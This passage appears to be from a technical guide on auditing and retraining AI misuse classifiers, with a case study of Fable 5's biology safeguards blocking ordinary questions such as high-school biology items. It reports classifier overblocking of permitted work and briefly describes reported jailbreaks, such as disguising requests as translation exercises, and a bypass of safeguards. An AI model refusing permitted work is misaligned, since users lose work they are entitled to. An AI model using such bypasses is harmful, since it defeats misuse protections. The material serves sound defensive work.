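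New attacks are harder to detect internally. Reports from red-teamers and other developers are probably the best trigger, and should lead to new seeds and a targeted search of traffic the classifier passed. Automated monitors can also help. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes one that tracks the incoming message stream as a whole and signals when it has changed enough to justify recalibration. Sangfor's system measures how far each message is from anything in the classifier's training data and sends groups of at least 30 unusual messages to human reviewers.

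A detector's results depend heavily on what it counts as unusual. Ming and colleagues also tried an existing method that looks for prompts with an abnormal form. It never flagged two of the new categories of harm, because people asked for those things in ordinary language. Many hazardous biology questions would look just as ordinary, so an auditor should keep reading a random sample of passed traffic even when nothing has been flagged.

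## From disagreement to repair: retraining the classifier or rewriting the policy

An audit gives the developer a list of exchanges on which the classifier and the experts disagree. The developer could add the whole list to the classifier's training data, with the experts' verdicts as labels. This works for exchanges where the classifier misapplied a clear rule, but it can do harm where the rule was unclear, the expert was wrong, or the classifier's input didn't include the message that mattered.

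### Five kinds of disagreement

The right repair depends on the cause, so the auditor should sort the disagreements before anyone retrains the classifier.

| Kind | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier error | Readers who see what the classifier saw agree on the verdict and cite a clause that settles it | Retrain the classifier |
| Unclear or missing rule | Readers agree on the facts but not on what the policy requires, or no clause applies | Amend the text, then relabel |
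| Expert error | A new reader, who doesn't know the first verdict, finds an overlooked fact or a misread clause | Correct the reference verdict |
| Missing context | The verdict changes when readers see more of the conversation | Show the classifier more |
| Safety margin | The developer decided in advance to block this content although the policy permits it | Move the threshold or leave it |

The auditor checks for expert error first, because a second reading takes minutes and can resolve the disagreement. The readers then look at the whole conversation, ask whether a clause of the policy settles the case, and compare the exchange with the developer's record of its safety margin. If none of these checks explains the disagreement, it is a classifier error.

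In the worked audit, the panel read 500 flagged exchanges and judged that the policy permitted 350 of them. Suppose the auditor sorts the 350 into 10 expert errors, 20 cases of missing context, 40 cases under an unclear rule, 200 cases inside the safety margin and 80 classifier errors. Each case represents 10 exchanges in the traffic, so correcting the classifier errors would remove about 800 of the 3,500 wrong flags, while giving up the safety margin would remove about 2,000. A developer who knew only that precision was 30% might spend weeks retraining the classifier and be disappointed by how few wrong flags that removed.

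The misses are harder to sort because the panel found only two. To learn which kinds are common, the developer has to collect more through other methods, such as seeding and red-teaming.

To test for missing context, readers judge the exchange twice, once with what the classifier saw and once with the full conversation. Suppose a user asks how to keep a bacterial culture alive on a long journey. The policy probably permits an answer, unless the user said twenty messages earlier that they wanted to make people ill. If the classifier reads only the latest exchange and lets it through, the auditor doesn't count that as a classifier error. But the developer can tell from the number of such cases how much it would gain by letting the classifier read further back.

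### How wide a safety margin should be

A safety margin can be a reasonable choice even if nearly every block inside it is wrong. Suppose a wrong block costs $c$, a miss costs $m$, and the classifier's score can be converted into a probability $p$ that the exchange violates the policy. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + m}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong block, the developer should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a violation. The margin is then everything between 0.1% and 50%, and precision near the 0.1% end will be close to zero.

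The formula also shows why rerouting goes with wide margins. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic argued that an answer from a weaker model is a far better experience than a refusal. If rerouting a harmless request is a tenth as bad for the user as refusing it, the threshold in the example drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. Nobody knows the harm from a miss to within a factor of ten, and a classifier's scores are least reliable as probabilities when those probabilities are tiny. So the formula is more useful for showing which way to move the threshold than for setting it.

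A developer can build the margin by lowering the threshold or by labeling harmless exchanges on chosen topics as "block" in the training data. The developer can reverse a lower threshold in minutes, but it blocks exchanges that scored just below the old one, and these may not be on the topics the developer is worried about. Changing the labels gives more control over the topics, but the developer has to relabel and retrain to undo it.

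The auditor needs evidence that the margin existed before the audit, because otherwise the developer could excuse any mistaken block as caution. If the margin comes from the threshold, the developer can record both the score above which it believes exchanges violate the policy and the lower score above which it blocks them. Blocked exchanges that score between the two belong to the margin. If the margin comes from the labels, the developer can keep a dated list of topics that the policy permits but the classifier blocks for now. A block that fits neither record counts as an ordinary disagreement.

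### What the wrong repair does

The most damaging mistake is probably to train the classifier on labels made under an unsettled rule. Suppose, for the rule against "detailed protocols" again, that 100 audited exchanges list materials without quantities, and the experts disagree about whether such a list is detailed. By majority vote, they label 55 as violations and 45 as permitted, but each label depends mostly on which experts read the exchange.

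If the developer trains on these verdicts, the classifier may learn some accidental difference between the two groups of exchanges, such as length. Even if it learned all 100 labels perfectly, it would agree with the panel in the next audit on only 50.5% of the exchanges (0.55² + 0.45²), because a new panel with the same inclinations would again call each exchange a violation 55% of the time. A classifier that blocked every exchange would agree with that panel on 55%.

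The drafters should first decide whether a list of materials counts. The panel then judges the 100 exchanges again under the amended text, and only the new labels go into training, so that the classifier doesn't enforce a rule that nobody chose.

An expert's error can multiply in training because developers often have a language model write many variants of each training example. If a tired expert marks one harmless question about cell culture as a violation and the model writes 50 variants of it, the classifier trains on 51 examples that teach it to block questions about cell culture. A second reading before the label enters the training data takes little effort by comparison.

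Retraining can't help when the classifier doesn't see the context it needs, because it would have to give different verdicts on identical text. For example, training an output-only classifier to block the answers that disguised reagents as food flavourings would mostly have taught it to block recipes.

A developer can also mistakenly amend the policy when the classifier was at fault. Suppose the policy already forbids protocols in any form, but the classifier passes protocols laid out as tables. If the drafters add "including in tables", the classifier won't change until someone retrains it, and later readers may wonder whether the policy permits protocols in other forms.

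If the developer mistakes margin blocks for classifier errors and trains on them as harmless examples, it shrinks the margin without anyone having decided to, and if it mistakes real errors for margin blocks, nobody fixes them. For example, blocking routine debugging protects no one unless debugging requests resemble attacks so closely that attacks could hide among them.

### Fable 5's biology safeguards

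Anthropic's biology safeguards for Fable 5 went through a full cycle of complaint, rewriting and retraining in the summer of 2026. The company released the model on 9 June. The classifiers on its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class were better than specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

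Anthropic launched the model without waiting for a more precise classifier, which it estimated would take weeks or months. It rerouted most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (later Opus 5), and told users each time. Anthropic calls such a reroute a *fallback*. It introduced the 30-day retention rule with the launch, partly to help it find and reduce false positives.

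The complaints started within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Some observers guessed that the system was also weighing users' earlier conversations and profiles, in which case the classifier may have had too much context rather than too little. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users' sessions stopped mid-task.

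An anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put numbers on the problem. The tester gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
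| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8, which the tester used for comparison, answered all 120.

Anthropic first spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe the permitted uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts. It then retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised text. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5.

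### Were the early blocks false positives?

Whether a block was a mistake depends on whether it is judged by harm or by Anthropic's intentions. "What is protein?" is a harmless question, but blocking it was consistent with the company's intention to block almost all biology.

The anonymous test shows how much the standard matters. The tester called all 43 blocks false positives because the questions were harmless, and concluded that the classifier couldn't tell coursework from research. But if the aim in June was to block nearly all biology, the classifier did exactly as intended on high-school biology, and its clearest errors were the four virology questions it let through. (The tester also made much of the fact that the safeguards blocked more high-school biology than virology. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large in one direction or the other would arise by chance about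 one time in ten.)

An audit would have compared the blocks with the written policy, but Anthropic has not published the June constitution. If that constitution required the classifier to block biology in general, the blocks followed the policy and the rule was too broad for ordinary users. If it permitted school biology and Anthropic had set a very low threshold for blocking, the blocks resulted from that safety margin. The August repair suggests the text was at least part of the cause, since Anthropic would not have needed to add so many benign uses if the constitution had already covered them. In either case, retraining on more examples that followed the June rules would not have helped.

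Anthropic gives two explanations for the improvement, which an auditor would want to separate. Its diagram shows the boundary moving through the safety margin towards dual-use content, so the classifier blocks less. It also describes the classifier as better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. A developer can move the boundary just by raising a threshold, which loses some recall, whereas better discrimination between the questions makes the classifier more accurate. Judging the same exchanges under both constitutions with both classifiers would show how much each change contributed.

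Anthropic's August announcement gives no recall figures and no measure of expert agreement, but the 85% drop in fallbacks allows a limited inference. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks in the tests and the new one caused 150, all on requests that the old one had also caught. If the new classifier still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, at most 150 of the original 1,000 requests were of that kind. If 250 were, at least 100 of them now reach Fable 5. The published figures are consistent with either case, although the first seems more likely given how much ordinary biology the old classifier blocked.

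Anthropic's August announcement reported an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks generally, but its September announcement described the same improvement as an 85% fall in fallbacks on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 800 of the original 1,000 fallbacks were on benign elementary questions, the September wording would mean 680 fewer fallbacks, or 68% of the total. The August wording would mean 850 fewer, so at least 50 other requests would have gained access too. The two descriptions match only if nearly all the original fallbacks were on benign elementary questions.

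A vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same request, and no edit to the classifier will solve this problem for professional biologists, because the request doesn't show who sent it. Anthropic addresses this with a verification programme that gives vetted life scientists more permissive safeguards. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the latest version of the model still sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, and affected research teams can apply to the programme.

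### The retraining loop

Retraining starts with the expert labels that remain after the sorting. A few hundred exchanges are too few to train a classifier well, so a language model writes variants of each one, changing the wording, language, format and disguise but not the substance. An expert should check a sample of the variants, because a small change can turn a violation into a permitted question and make the label wrong.

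The developer also needs *harmless near-neighbours*, permitted exchanges that share the vocabulary and style of the violations. If every training example that mentions a virus is a violation, the classifier can score perfectly on the training data by blocking every exchange that contains the word. A near-neighbour of an exchange about making a virus more transmissible might be a question about why transmissibility varies between seasons. Exchanges that the audit found to be wrongly flagged are especially good near-neighbours because they come from real users and the old classifier misclassified them.

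Retraining may shift all of the classifier's scores up or down, so the developer needs to choose a new threshold. They can do this by setting a target flag rate on harmless traffic or by requiring a minimum recall on known violations, but only the second method limits how many violations are missed. If the resulting threshold flags too much harmless traffic, the classifier needs more work.

The new classifier can then run in shadow while the old one still makes the decisions. This allows a very economical comparison, because the experts only need to read exchanges on which the two classifiers differ. Suppose the old classifier flags the 5,000 exchanges of the worked audit, the new one flags 4,000, and 3,500 of these are the same:

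| | Exchanges | Violations | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the old classifier | 1,500 | 60 | 1,440 |
| Flagged only by the new classifier | 500 | 210 | 290 |

The new classifier loses 60 correct flags and gains 210, so it catches 1,650 violations, up from 1,500 with the old one. Wrong flags fall from 3,500 to 2,350. The experts can establish the changes by reading these 2,000 exchanges, or a random sample of them.

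The comparison avoids the main difficulty in estimating recall, which is that nobody knows how many violations both classifiers missed. Both recalls have the same unknown total as their denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\text{recall}_{\text{new}}}{\text{recall}_{\text{old}}} = \frac{1{,}650}{1{,}500} = 1.10$$

The new classifier's recall is a tenth higher than the old one's, whether the old one's was 58% or 28%. Anthropic could have checked its biology update in this way without a laborious search for misses. If experts had read a random 1,000 of the requests that the new classifier released and found no violations, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of released requests that were violations.

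Shadow running can't fully test the new classifier when the old one stops an answer partway, because the new one then has no complete answer to score. The developer can finish the answer offline, in a secure system, and run both classifiers on the result.

The last step is a release test with conditions that the developer sets in advance. Reasonable conditions would be that recall on unused seeds does not fall under any clause, that wrong flags stay within a limit in each domain, and that every product is running the new version. Developers can release the classifier to a small share of traffic first and keep the old one ready to restore if something goes wrong.

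### Rapid response

The slow parts of this loop are the expert reading and the policy rewriting. In *rapid response*, a shortened loop for newly discovered jailbreaks, a language model writes variations on the reported attack, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report that creating a new classifier this way takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, though deployment sometimes takes days longer.

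Fast repair matters because attackers can use a jailbreak until someone blocks it. If a new one appears every 30 days on average and works for three days, attackers have a working method about 10% of the time. Anthropic expected the most serious jailbreaks, those that are highly effective, publicly known and work on most questions in a domain, to be available on at most about 10 to 20% of days.

The company tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had written against an earlier classifier. It split them in half by date, trained a new classifier on variations of the earlier prompts, and tested it on the later ones. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%.

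Splitting by date was a good choice because people who find a trick that works tend to reuse it with small changes, and a random split would have put near-copies of the same prompt in both halves. But the later prompts came from the same red-teaming exercise, and the people writing them were trying to beat the old classifier. Attackers facing the new one would have adapted to it, so 0.53% is probably too optimistic for live use. Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get around such measures entirely and to require a different kind of defence.

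The drawback was that the rate of wrong blocks on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by generating more harmless advanced biology (more near-neighbours) for the training data, but the report contains no test of that.

These results are more than a year old, but the response to Amazon's findings about Fable 5 in June 2026 had a similar outcome. It blocked the reported technique almost entirely but wrongly flagged more coding requests. Neither result shows how well the repair works on attacks that nobody has reported yet. The split by date comes closer to showing this, since at least the test prompts were new.

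The Amazon case also shows how hard it can be to tolerate a breach of the safety margin. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked out of caution, and many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. On that account, the bypass breached the safety margin but was not a dangerous miss, and leaving it alone would have been defensible. But the US government had responded to the report by placing export controls on the model, and Anthropic had suspended access for all users. Anthropic trained the stricter classifier within 18 days, and it wrongly flagged ordinary programmers' work.

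### Audit cases in the training data

The violations a classifier misses in an audit are excellent training examples, because they are real and the classifier is known to fail on them. But once the developer has trained on them, they are useless for measuring improvement. The retrained classifier might catch 98% of the 300 violations it was trained on and 65% of new ones, and a developer who retested it on the old cases would see only the 98%.

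Test cases can also leak indirectly. If a language model writes variants of a test case, training on them gives the classifier most of the answer. The drafters may also copy an audited exchange into the policy as a worked example, and the developer may then generate training data from it. The safest approach is to split the audited exchanges as soon as the panel has judged them, using one part for repairs and holding back the other. The auditor should split them by account or attack style, because two exchanges from the same user can be nearly identical.

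A locked set becomes less reliable as it is reused to compare versions of a classifier, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose engineers build 20 versions, each with a true recall of 80%, and test them all on the same 300 seeds. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 84% by chance. In practice the versions will share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the winner's score will still tend to be too high. The developer should test the chosen version once more on seeds that weren't used to choose it.

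### Learning only from flags

Most of the developer's expert labels will probably come from flagged exchanges, because those are easy to collect. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*. In the standard example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if it releases the defendant, so its records contain no outcomes for the people it detained.

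For a classifier that learns from its own flags, the missing cases are the violations it passed. Suppose that each round of retraining removes 40% of the wrong flags and, by mistake, also releases 5% of the correct ones. Starting from the worked audit, this happens over four rounds:

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500 | 3,500 | 30% | 58% |
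| After one round | 1,425 | 2,100 | 40% | 55% |
| After four rounds | 1,222 | 454 | 73% | 47% |

A developer who reads only flagged traffic sees precision more than double. The 278 violations that the classifier has stopped catching are now in the passed traffic, which no one reads, so they never return as training examples. The classifier also learns nothing from the 1,090 violations it missed at the start.

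Unlike a court, the developer can look at the missing cases, because an expert can judge a passed exchange just as well as a flagged one. Training doesn't require a random sample, so the developer can search wherever misses are likely, such as just below the threshold or among exchanges that a second detector has marked. As a further safeguard, before each new version goes live, the shadow comparison sends experts the exchanges that version would release.

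### Repairing what people report

Reported errors are a useful starting point, but a developer can easily fix those cases and nothing else. If a jailbreak disguises a forbidden request as a translation exercise, a classifier trained on that exact prompt may still miss the same trick in a summary or crossword. Engineers should first work out why the classifier failed, then write training examples that share the cause but look different. To test the repair, they can leave one form of the trick, such as crosswords, entirely out of the training data and check whether the retrained classifier catches it.

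Complaints about wrong blocks need the same care. Fable 5 was answering "What is protein?" within days of the launch, but the broader repair took until August. If engineers had just added the most ridiculed questions to the training data as harmless examples, the jokes might have stopped while students still had trouble with less quotable questions.

Which errors users report also affects which ones the developer repairs first. Users notice wrong blocks at once, post about them and may switch to another provider. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. A user who gets an answer the policy forbids has no such complaint. The resulting pressure to loosen the classifier can be justified, as it was for school biology, and still lead the developer to neglect recall.

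In the Amazon case, the pressure was instead for a stricter classifier, because outside researchers had made a bypass visible to the government. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common scale for such findings. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale could help developers avoid overreacting to a minor bypass that gets a lot of attention, but it can rank only the jailbreaks that someone has reported.

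The developer can reserve part of the experts' time for traffic the classifier passed, however many complaints come in, so that it doesn't set priorities based only on visible errors. It can also hold back any update that reduces wrong flags until the experts have read a sample of what the update lets through.
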